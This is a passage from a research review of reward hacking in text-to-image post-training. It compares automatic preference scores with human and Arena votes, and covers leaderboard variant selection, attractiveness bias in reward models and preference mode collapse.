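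The corrected score detected the over-optimisation, but it still ranks both Flow-GRPO copies above the base model, which people chose for quality about twice as often as one copy and four times as often as the other. That ranking could be fair if legible text is worth the loss in quality. But the constant 3 determines how much loss is acceptable, and nothing in the user study supports that choice. If the formula subtracted 2, the later copy would score slightly higher than the earlier one, and the chart would no longer show the over-optimisation. If it subtracted 3.2, the later copy would fall below the base model.

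UnifiedReward also makes errors. It rated the earlier copy's match to the prompt slightly above the base model's (3.29 against 3.26), while people more often chose the base model on that question. When the researchers trained on GenEval instead, the match rating rose as the hacking got worse, because GenEval prompts mention only objects and their attributes, so a missing background doesn't lower the rating. They left that rating out of the GenEval version of the formula, which they could do only because they already knew what the hacking looked like. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected score reflects the trend of hacking but can't measure its degree precisely.

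### Equal rewards, unequal pictures

GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO copy had the same reward but very different quality votes. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same thing with another method, Adv-GRPO, which keeps training the reward model along with the generator. When the generator's pictures average a higher score than a set of reference pictures, they treat this as a sign of possible hacking and train the reward model to tell the two sets apart. They can't train an OCR program this way, so for the text reward they add a second reward for resembling a reference picture.

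In one user study, 12 experts compared pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 models trained with Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO. They judged aesthetics, match to the prompt and quality, using 100 prompts for each reward. With PickScore as the reward, the experts chose Adv-GRPO's picture for quality 70.0% of the time, although the two methods had nearly equal scores (22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, up from 21.70 for the base model). With the OCR reward, both methods reached 0.91, but Adv-GRPO won 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics.

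The 70.0% and 72.4% in the paper's abstract are win rates for two different models, though the abstract presents them as if they described one. The 70.0% is a win rate over Flow-GRPO on quality, according to the results section, though the introduction calls it aesthetics. The 72.4% is a win rate over the base model on aesthetics, for a generator whose reward came from DINOv2 features instead of PickScore.

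The DINOv2-trained generator is the study's best evidence against PickScore. Its PickScore was only 21.90, barely above the base model's and 0.92 below Flow-GRPO's. If one point of PickScore equals one unit of strength in the Bradley–Terry formula, people should choose the Flow-GRPO image about 70% of the time. Instead, the experts preferred the DINOv2-trained generator on quality 93.5% of the time. Quality is only part of preference, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

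Mao and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with the base model, which many studies don't do. Flow-GRPO lost on quality after training on PickScore, and on both quality and aesthetics after training on the OCR reward. Adv-GRPO trained on PickScore won 72.6% of comparisons with the base model on aesthetics, but even it tended to lose on quality. Startsev and colleagues had found a similar split in generators tuned without any reward, whose images looked better but had more defects.

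I would not read the 70.0% as a pure measure of how much hacking Adv-GRPO prevents, though.

The reference pictures came from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, and Flow-GRPO didn't use them, so part of the win may come from imitating better pictures. Imitation can't explain the whole win, because the DINOv2-trained generator also won over 70% of comparisons with a version that had only ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

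### A gold score and 100 pairs

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trace some of Flow-GRPO's over-optimisation to a faulty limit on updates. At each denoising step, Flow-GRPO divides the step's probability under the updated generator by its probability under the previous version. Once this ratio passes a set limit, a high-scoring picture should stop changing the generator further. But in their measurements, the ratios averaged below 1 and none reached the upper limit. GRPO-Guard recentres the ratios so that the limit works, and evens out the size of the updates across steps.

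The paper measures hacking with a composite gold score built from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Each score is divided by the base model's, and the three results are averaged, so the base model has a gold score of 1. These are the results for SD3.5-M.

| Reward | Base model | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Gold score, Flow-GRPO | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
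| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

People then compared 100 pairs of pictures from the two methods, with GenEval and text accuracy as the training rewards. They judged image quality, match to the prompt and overall quality, and the paper reports a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall quality. This confirms the gold score's ranking of the two methods. But nobody compared either GenEval-trained model with the base model, so the study doesn't test whether both are worse than the base model, as their gold scores of 0.84 and 0.89 imply.

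The paper reports no human comparison for PickScore, where one would have been most useful. Flow-GRPO's gold score rose by 16%, but its sample pictures had distorted bodies, and different starting noises produced nearly identical faces. The gold score probably did not reflect these flaws because its component scores overlap with PickScore. Liu and colleagues suspected the same overlap in the metrics for their own PickScore run.

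Dividing by the base model's score is also questionable for ImageReward, because its scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would not change which picture it predicts people prefer, but it would raise Flow-GRPO's gold score for text accuracy from 0.88 to 0.92.

The supplement to the conference version of *GRPO-Guard* (2026) adds a comparison of GRPO-Guard and Flow-GRPO on the text task, both with the KL penalty. GRPO-Guard had the higher gold score, but the comparison did not include human votes.

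### Higher preference scores, lower ratings

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of preference scores with human ratings. Shen, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with five methods, including their own Direct-Align and SRPO. Ten annotators, trained by three experts, rated pictures for 500 prompts as excellent, good, pass or fail, with five annotators for each prompt. The last two columns show the percentage of ratings that were excellent.

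| Training method | HPSv2.1 (trained) | ImageReward | PickScore | Realism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.289 | 1.115 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 1.178 | 22.93 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

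The first four methods all raised HPSv2.1 and both held-out scores, but annotators gave each of the four models fewer excellent ratings overall than the base model. The scores alone would have made all four runs look successful. The drop in excellent ratings for DRaFT-LV is small enough to be noise. The researchers also wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which may not have been as well tuned as the originals.

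SRPO scores each picture twice with HPSv2.1, first with a phrase for a wanted quality (such as realism) added to the prompt, then with a phrase for an unwanted one. It trains the generator on the difference between the two scores. If HPSv2.1 gives reddish pictures an extra 0.02 whatever the prompt, the extra cancels out, so turning pictures red doesn't raise the reward. Because SRPO never trains on the plain score, the fact that this score stayed at 0.289 is not evidence for or against hacking.

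The paper states that "no reward hacking is observed" with SRPO. This statement refers to sample pictures from a comparison of three reward models, while the human ratings cover only the version trained on HPSv2.1. The ratings support the claim well for that version, at least for single pictures. They can't rule out a loss of variety, because annotators never judged a set of pictures from the same prompt.

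The training also aimed for realism, but only a quarter of the prompts came from the benchmark's photo category. A drift towards photographs could have spoiled the images for some of the other prompts. If this drift happened, the large rise in overall ratings suggests that annotators didn't mind much.

Shen, Li and colleagues also asked annotators about hacking directly, which is unusual. They used Direct-Align to train three generators on PickScore, one on only the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, one on only the last quarter, and one on all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three generators' pictures and marked the worst one as hacked if it was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked the generator trained on the last quarter most often. The test ranks the three generators but doesn't measure how common hacking was in each, since a damaged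 picture isn't marked when another one is worse.

### An earlier method with the same idea

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had already compared one picture's scores under different prompts. Their reward, TextNorm, uses a set of contrasting prompts, such as "three dogs" when the user asked for two. If r₀ is the picture's score with the real prompt and r₁ to r_m are its scores with the others,

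TextNorm = exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_m/τ))

where τ sets how sharply it separates them. With τ = 1, a score of 2 for the real prompt and 1 for a single contrasting prompt give 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores still gives 0.73, so a picture gains nothing from a feature that raises its score with every prompt.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a TextNorm version of ImageReward and PickScore combined. Three annotators compared 60 sets of four pictures from this model with sets from the base model and from models trained on ImageReward or PickScore alone. After supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring pictures, the TextNorm model won about twice as many comparisons as it lost on how well the pictures matched the prompt, and image quality was similar. After reinforcement learning, its advantage in matching the prompt was larger, but its image quality was worse.

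Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that mostly reflected how well images matched the prompt. The formula may also be responsible. Good lighting and correct anatomy can raise a picture's score with every prompt, so TextNorm cancels the credit for them along with the biases. SRPO partly avoids this by including a quality people want, such as realism, in one of its two prompts.

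### A win over a rival

*HPSv3++* reports a simpler study. The researchers trained Qwen-Image twice with identical settings, once on HPSv3++ and once on HPSv3. For each of 100 prompts, twelve annotators compared a pair of images and chose the one that matched the prompt better and had better overall visual quality. They chose the image from the model trained on HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time.

Because the settings were identical, the reward model is the likely cause of the gap. But the single question doesn't show whether the winner followed prompts better or just produced nicer-looking images.

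The study also leaves out the base model, the original Qwen-Image. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the HPSv3++ version's 77.5% win rate over the HPSv3 version is a lead of 1.24 units of strength. If training on HPSv3 had left the generator 1.5 units below the base model, the HPSv3++ version would still be 0.26 units below it and would lose about 57% of comparisons with it. Nothing suggests that the damage was that bad, but the published win rate would be the same if it had been.

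### People and Gemini on the same pairs

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared human votes with the judgments of a vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, on six pairs of models based on SD3.5-M. Every pair included the same model, trained on a reward that combined PickScore with a checklist of details from the prompt. The other models were the base model, three models each trained on a single preference score, one trained on four such scores together, and DreamSync, which repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own best pictures.

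Participants had to choose one of two images shown side by side in random order, without seeing Gemini's verdict. The middle columns show how often the combined-reward model won. The last column estimates how often each opponent would beat the base model, using the human votes and the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Opponent | Human votes | Win rate, people | Win rate, Gemini | Opponent against base model (estimate) |
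|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% | 77.5% | 6% |
| Trained on four scores | 242 | 70.2% | 71.7% | 35% |
| DreamSync | 211 | 64.9% | 74.2% | 41% |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% | 77.3% | 43% |
| Trained on PickScore | 274 | 56.2% | 59.8% | 50% |
| Base model | 760 | 55.9% | 60.9% | |

People and Gemini picked the same winner in all six comparisons. This is limited support for Gemini as a judge, because the same model won each time, and a judge with a general bias towards that model would also have picked it. Gemini gave the winning model a higher win rate than people did in five of the six comparisons. One possible reason is that another Gemini model wrote the checklists used to train the winning model, so the judge and the reward may both give higher scores for similar details.

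Gemini and the human voters disagreed more about how bad the losing models were. Gemini put the models trained on ImageReward and HPSv3 almost level, while the human votes imply that the HPSv3 model would beat the ImageReward one about 93% of the time. Ban and colleagues suggest that training on ImageReward left visible artefacts that bother people more than they affect Gemini's verdicts. They report a rank correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of win rates, though the published table gives 0.71. Both figures are imprecise because there are only six pairs.

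The estimates in the last column matter more for reward hacking. They assume that the Bradley–Terry formula holds across pairs, which can be checked for Gemini because its results include direct comparisons of some opponents with the base model. The formula predicts 31% for the HPSv3 model and 38% for the four-score model, and the direct comparisons gave 32.9% and 38.2%, so the assumption seems reasonable here.

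By these estimates, none of the models trained only on preference scores beat the base model. The model trained on ImageReward and the one trained on four scores were clearly worse, while the HPSv3 model's shortfall could be noise. The HPSv3 score had risen by about a third during training. The PickScore model came out even with the base model, which is compatible with Mao and colleagues' finding that PickScore training made pictures more attractive but less well made, since a single overall choice can hide both changes.

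Ban and colleagues added 496 of the 760 votes on the base model after seeing that this comparison was the closest. This raises the risk of a false positive, but the 425 to 335 split is wide enough that the preference is probably real.

### Preference as the reward climbs

Most of these studies test whether a new method makes better pictures than an older one at a similar reward or after similar training. This comparison is reasonable, but a new method can win it even when both generators have trained for too long. The older method may also be in the form most prone to reward hacking. Wang, Liang and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, and Mao and colleagues' high-scoring Flow-GRPO models also lacked it. With the penalty, PickScore reached only 21.84 in Mao and colleagues' test, so there was no high-scoring penalised model to show the experts.

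The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. Kim and colleagues used the earliest checkpoint at which the largest number of images outscored the base model's on the reward used in training. If that reward is flawed, the chosen checkpoint can come from well past the point where people would have stopped training. Kim and colleagues also tested on the same 30 prompts they had trained on, so the votes don't measure how well the models would do on new prompts.

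Of these studies, only *GDRO* asked people about more than one stage of the same method's training. Flow-GRPO's share of the quality votes fell from 17.9% after 160 steps to 8.1% after 400, against 33.1% for the base model. These two points show the decline only roughly, because quality had already dropped by step 160. People may have liked the images better after 50 steps, when the words were becoming legible and the letters were still a normal size, but none of the studies asked about that stage.

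## Live public voting on post-trained models

A public arena collects far more votes than most researchers could pay for, on prompts the researchers did not choose. The best known, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models, and now also ranks image generators.

### How votes become ratings

In Arena's voting procedure, described in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the user votes for the better result. The site identifies the models only after the vote. On 29 November 2026, Arena's ranking for art prompts covered 88 image generators and 953,510 votes.

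Many pairs of models rarely meet, so Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the fit predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even with no votes between A and C. Arena then puts the strengths on the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the earlier formula in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 points. A lead of 10 points means a win rate of 51.4%, 50 points means 57%, 100 points means 64% and 400 points means 91%. A rating gap that looks large can therefore mean a modest difference in how often people prefer a picture.

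### What changes when the public runs the study

Users choose the prompts in an arena, whereas the researcher chooses them in a commissioned study, so arena prompts reflect users' habits. After analysing over four million prompts, Arena put about 43% of them in a category for photorealistic and cinematic images. Some prompts didn't ask for a picture at all, such as one that asked for a one-page résumé. When Arena filtered out about 15% of prompts as unusable, strong models' ratings rose and weak models' ratings fell, as we would expect if votes on those prompts were random.

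The voter usually wrote the prompt and knows what it was meant to produce, which should help them notice when a generator has ignored part of it. But nobody trains voters or tells them to zoom in on details such as hands. Instead, Arena removes some votes afterwards. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns in September 2025 and duplicate votes on images in January 2026. The mix of voters also affects ratings. In May 2026, Arena revised the rating of the generator gpt-image-2, explaining that the new figure reflected Arena's full user base.

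Arena voters also give only an overall preference between single pictures, so the results can miss defects and a loss of variety, as in other pairwise studies. But the developer can't choose easy prompts, friendly raters or the best of several samples.

### A reward built from Arena's votes

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues used Arena to both train and test image generators. All six researchers are affiliated with the company that runs Arena, which gave them access to votes that outsiders don't have.

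Their reward model starts from the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers trained it on about five million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators. During training, they slightly varied each picture's brightness, contrast and colour and added faint noise, to make the scores less sensitive to these surface properties. They then used the reward model to train FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena users, with 24 pictures per prompt.

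When this preference score was the only reward, it kept rising while picture quality soon levelled off and then fell. Gemini 3.5 Flash, rather than people, judged quality by comparing pictures from five saved copies of the generator with the base model's on 1,000 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The best copy won 50.7% of comparisons. Gemini rated its pictures at least as good-looking as the base model's, but the pictures increasingly left out things the prompts asked for.

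A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave the preference-only generator a lower win rate of 41.7%. With PickScore as the reward, GPT-5.4 gave the higher win rate, 51.7% compared with Gemini's 46.1%. Each figure has a margin of about 2.5 points. Neither judge's results show a clear improvement from either reward, but they differ on which reward made the generator worse.

Neither result shows what Arena's voters would have thought, because the paper reports no live rating for a generator trained on preference alone. This gap is important because the reward model was supposed to predict those voters' choices, and they might have preferred the new pictures despite the missing details. A live rating could have shown whether the reward model predicted their choices wrongly or the voters gave less weight than Gemini to following the prompt.

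The damage was clearer on a second generator, Ideogram 4. After training on the Arena preference score plus a reward for legible text, it won only 26.6% of comparisons with its base model when Gemini judged and 28.5% when GPT-5.4 judged, so disagreement between the judges can't explain the result.

### Checklists for what the prompt asked for

Ban, Hsu and colleagues added two rewards based on checklists. For the first, Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into an average of about 18 yes/no questions. One user wanted a round logo with the name MaurzTV and no background, so the questions included whether the image was a logo, if it was round and if the name was clearly visible. If there is no logo, the question about its shape automatically counts as a "no". Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions during training, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

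A generator could earn this reward by crowding the picture with obvious versions of everything on the list. The second checklist therefore tests whether the picture is free of things the user didn't want. It applies only to strict prompts, which leave little room for additions and made up about 31% of the training prompts. "Cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest of the scene open, so an added garden isn't penalized. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the automatic classifier on 89.5% of decisions about which were strict.

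The table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the base model. The last column gives expected win rates calculated from the live ratings.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Live votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older scores, including PickScore and HPSv2 | 29.0% | 39.6% | |
| First checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% | |
| Arena preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | |
| Preference and first checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% | |
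| Preference and both checklists (first version) | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58% |
| The same, with a veto for known faults | 63.5% | 56.7% | |
| Average of the last two models (final version) | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60% |

The first checklist did badly by itself because the generator washed out detail and dropped the requested style. Combining it with the preference score worked much better, probably because each reward penalizes exploits of the other. Leaving out an object to get a prettier composition lowers the checklist score, and drawing every object in a bare, flat scene lowers the preference score.

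Over the remaining steps, GPT-5.4's figure rose only from 55.7% to 57.2%, which is within the margin of error, while Gemini's rose by seven points. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, which may have biased Gemini's verdicts, as in the Arena-T2I Hard study. When PickScore replaced the Arena score, however, GPT-5.4's figure rose from 53.7% to 62.3% over the same steps.

### Why a veto beat an added reward

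The researchers examined 205 failures of the first version and found two recurring faults. The generator sometimes added unrequested, garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also tended towards photorealism when the prompt named another style, so a request for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow produced something like a photograph. Both faults persisted after training with both checklists. The audit didn't cover the preference-only generator, so it doesn't show how common the faults were in that generator's images.

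The researchers built a detector for each fault and tried two ways of using them. One gives a picture extra reward for passing. The other, the veto, takes away any benefit a faulty picture gets from the preference score. The method first standardises that score, so that an average picture has a score z of 0. If a detector finds a fault,

vetoed score = min(z, 0)

A faulty picture with a score of 1.5 therefore drops to 0, while one with a score of −0.8 stays at −0.8. A clean picture's score does not change.

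Suppose instead that a clean picture earns one extra point. A faulty picture with a preference score of 2.5 still beats a clean one with 1.2, because the clean one's total is only 2.2. A picture with garbled text can therefore still win if its preference score is high enough. With the veto, the faulty picture scores 0 and loses to the clean one, which scores 1.2.

The extra point also helps dull pictures. A clean picture with a score of −0.5 ends at 0.5 and beats a faulty one with 0.2. The generator could learn to earn the point by making plain pictures in which the detectors find nothing. The veto leaves the clean picture at −0.5, so being clean never earns reward.

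Judged by Gemini, the veto version had a win rate of 63.5% and the added-reward version 52.6%. Judged by GPT-5.4, the rates were 56.7% and 47.3%. The gap was wider with PickScore as the preference reward. Each version comes from a single training run, but four large differences in the same direction are good evidence for the veto.

But the first version, which had no detectors, scored about the same as the veto version with both judges. With the veto, clean text decided 9% of the generator's wins, compared with 3% for the first version. The two versions also lost on mostly different prompts, so the researchers averaged the two versions' weights to produce the final version.

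### What 69 points are worth

Arena's users then compared the trained generators with other models on the site, without knowing which was which. The base FLUX.2-dev, which the researchers served with the same settings, was rated 1132.8 ± 14. The first trained version reached 1190.3, and the final version reached 1202.1 ± 13.

Arena's voters preferred the final version to the base model. Its lead of 69 points means that they should choose its picture about 60% of the time. If the two margins of error are independent 95% margins, the lead is probably between 50 and 88 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 57% to 62%.

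The final version is rated 12 points higher than the first, but this lead is smaller than the margin of error on the final version's rating. A 12-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.7%, which would take about 6,800 direct comparisons to detect with 80% power. The votes therefore don't show that averaging the two models helped, and they don't test the veto separately.

Ideogram 4's score rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1223.5 ± 13 after training with both checklists and the text reward. This put it above every open model on the leaderboard of 4 September 2026, but the gain corresponds to a win rate of only about 53% against the model before this training.

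Both FLUX.2-dev results fell between the two judges' figures, closer to GPT-5.4's. Gemini's figures for the gain seem too high, as they usually were in the Arena-T2I Hard human study. The comparison is loose because Arena's users wrote their own prompts and its ratings draw on votes against many other models.

### A taste that voters share

Arena's users supplied the votes that trained the reward model, the training prompts, and the votes in the final test. New votes can still show where the reward model mispredicts what these voters like. If it had scored garbled text highly and voters disliked it, the generator's rating would have been lower. But if Arena's users like attractive faces or a cinematic finish more than most people do, a generator that learned to produce them would get a higher rating, and new votes from the same users couldn't reveal the difference in taste.

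Photorealistic and cinematic prompts are the most common kind on Arena, and votes on them may have caused the drift to photorealism by training the reward model to favour a photographic look for all prompts. If this explanation is right, the trained generator's ratings should rise most on photorealistic prompts and rise less, or even fall, on art and cartoons. Arena publishes separate rankings by type of prompt that could be used to test this, but the paper gives only overall ratings.

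Some of its other results make it unlikely that the gains reflect only the tastes of Arena's voters. The full recipe also worked with PickScore, which was trained on votes from a different site. That version beat the base model in 62.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 62.3% of those judged by GPT-5.4. The first version's win rate, also judged by Gemini, rose from 53.7% when the reward model was trained on 10,000 Arena votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all of them, so the votes seem to contain information that isn't specific to the people who cast them. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, the final version won 60.1% of comparisons.

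That last test used different prompts but kept Gemini as the judge. Showing the Arena-trained and PickScore-trained versions to both Arena's voters and people who have never used Arena would give stronger evidence. If only Arena's voters preferred the Arena-trained version, part of its rating would reflect their particular tastes.

### Testing many models and publishing one

A developer can fit a model to an arena's voters without training on any votes, by submitting many variants and releasing the one voters like best. The main evidence concerns language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4.

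Choosing the highest rating among several variants inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because every rating includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097.

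Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. They do, and with margins of about 20 points, a gap of 17 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But such chance gaps are also why picking the higher rating works. Arena had a stronger objection to a simulation in which testing ten variants added about 100 points. That result depended on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' ratings would spread. Elsewhere in the paper, the gain is about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

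A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and chance would inflate the top rating among 50 equally good variants by about 14 points. With only 1,000 votes each, the top rating among 27 variants would be inflated by about 22 points, which is more than Ideogram 4 gained from training. If Arena then added 2,000 votes to the first 1,000, the inflation would shrink to about 7 points.

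If the variants really differ in how much they please Arena's voters, the selected variant keeps its lead in fresh votes, whether or not other people would notice an improvement. Arena argues that any sizeable boost must come from a better model, but this is true only if pleasing its voters counts as being better. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which Arena described Meta's leaderboard entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version of the model to the site.

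Training on an arena's data can have a similarly narrow effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a language model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't measure how a live rating would change.

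Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, promised to mark a rating as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Since September 2025, any model that went through anonymous testing has been labeled "preliminary" until it collects enough votes after its release. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. The label addresses scores inflated by luck, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many variants a developer tried.

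The live ratings of FLUX.2-dev should be free of this bias if the researchers reported every model they submitted, because they chose which saved copies to test using Gemini's judgements, not live votes. Commercial developers have a stronger reason to choose models by the votes themselves. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) advertises a gain of 79 points over the company's previous generator, which corresponds to a 61% win rate. Luck in choosing among equal variants could hardly produce a gain that large, but we can't tell from the rating alone how much of it would hold for people outside Arena.

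## Biases and blind spots in human preference

Votes from people outside Arena would show whether a generator had learned one site's tastes, but they would not remove errors that most people share. A vote records which picture someone picked after a brief look, and they might prefer a different one after thinking about it or using the generator for a month. Human choice is therefore also a proxy, and training can exploit it. Voters sometimes reward a quality that has little to do with how good the picture is. At other times they judge sensibly, but one pair of pictures isn't enough to reveal the fault.

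### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good picture. Their analysis covers 47 people recruited online, who each ranked 20 sets of four portraits. Participants believed that AI had generated all the portraits, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. The researchers asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

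The main test compares only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally well made. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The bias was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). The paper gives no effect size for these tests, so the size of the bias is unclear. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had just placed first.

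Mannering and colleagues simulated Elo ratings from the participants' choices to estimate the effect on a leaderboard. When they matched less attractive photographs (average rating 34) against more attractive generated faces (68), the generated faces led by 124 points, a win rate of about 67%. When they matched more attractive photographs (64) against less attractive generated faces (54), the photographs led by only 12 points.

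The first result supports the claim that people prefer attractive faces even at lower fidelity, but only if the photographs looked better made than the generated faces. The second result casts some doubt on whether they did, because better-made pictures of more attractive people should have won easily. An automatic detector rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but it may use traces that people can't see.

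The 124 points also come from pairs chosen for their large gap in attractiveness. If a tenth of an arena's comparisons showed faces like these, and the two models were otherwise equal, the more flattering model would win 51.7% of all comparisons and lead by about 12 points. That is still as large as the gap between the first and final versions of FLUX.2-dev on Arena.

### From votes to reward models and generators

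The same bias appears in reward models. Mannering and colleagues used an editing network to vary 40 attributes, such as age, face shape and attractiveness, one at a time in 100 portraits. They measured how strongly each edit correlated with each model's score. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from four models of human preference, HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It was not among the top five for CLIP, the network several of these models started from, so the bias probably came from the preference training.

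ImageReward had a weaker correlation of 0.30. Its annotators' instructions stressed fidelity and match to the prompt more than personal taste. This fits the effect of wording in the user study, but the models also differ in other ways.

An edit meant to change attractiveness may change other things too, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs. HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections. By that measure, attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, which is enough that a model trained to raise them could learn to generate more attractive people.

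Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces from both generators became increasingly attractive, according to a network trained on people's attractiveness labels. The faces also became younger and more often female, and the face generator often turned non-white faces white.

The researchers' clearest case of reward hacking used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The generator PixArt-α could follow it, and its faces had a predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, which is calculated partly from the prompt and should have penalised a mismatch. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and predicted attractiveness rose to 0.87.

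### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score S according to the face's predicted attractiveness A:

corrected score = S + β₀A + β₁

If β₀ is −2, a face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 loses 1.8 points and one with 0.3 loses 0.6. A program chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise

(change in the scores)² + λ × (mutual information between A and the corrected score)

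Mutual information is zero when a face's attractiveness doesn't help predict its score, and λ sets the weight given to reducing mutual information relative to preserving the original scores. The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

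This test shows that the correction removes most of the correlation, but not that the corrected scores measure quality better. A malformed face is probably also less attractive, so the correction may restore some of the points that the image deserved to lose. The researchers also did not train a generator on the corrected score. The predictor matched the attractiveness labels on 81% of test photographs, so such training could push the generator toward faces that people find attractive but the predictor does not label as attractive.

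### Colour and other salient cues

Faces are the best-studied case, but other eye-catching features can also decide a vote. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) examined style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. In 18,747 comparisons, people preferred one result for its style and the other for how well it kept the content. Their overall choice followed style 80.3% of the time. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary prompts, since style is the point of style transfer, but it shows that strong colour and texture can outweigh damage to the content.

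Vivid colour needs its own test, because people may like strong colour where it suits the picture, while a reward model trained on their choices learns to favour it everywhere. *PREEN* (2026) has a useful design. Raters compared a vivid version of a colour edit with the default version, and answered separate questions about the match to a reference style and about looks, which a single preference question would have mixed.

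### Preference Mode Collapse

Voters can also choose the better picture every time and still not notice that a generator has lost its variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term Preference Mode Collapse for post-training that makes a generator converge on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures.

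Suppose a base model draws a prompt in four styles equally often, and people choose the first style over each of the others 60% of the time. A post-trained model that draws only the first style would win half of the quarter of comparisons in which the base model also uses that style, and 60% of the rest, for an overall win rate of 57.5%. If it drew the first style only half the time and split the rest evenly among the others, its win rate would be 52.5%. Pairwise voting therefore favours the model with no variety, even though every vote is reasonable.

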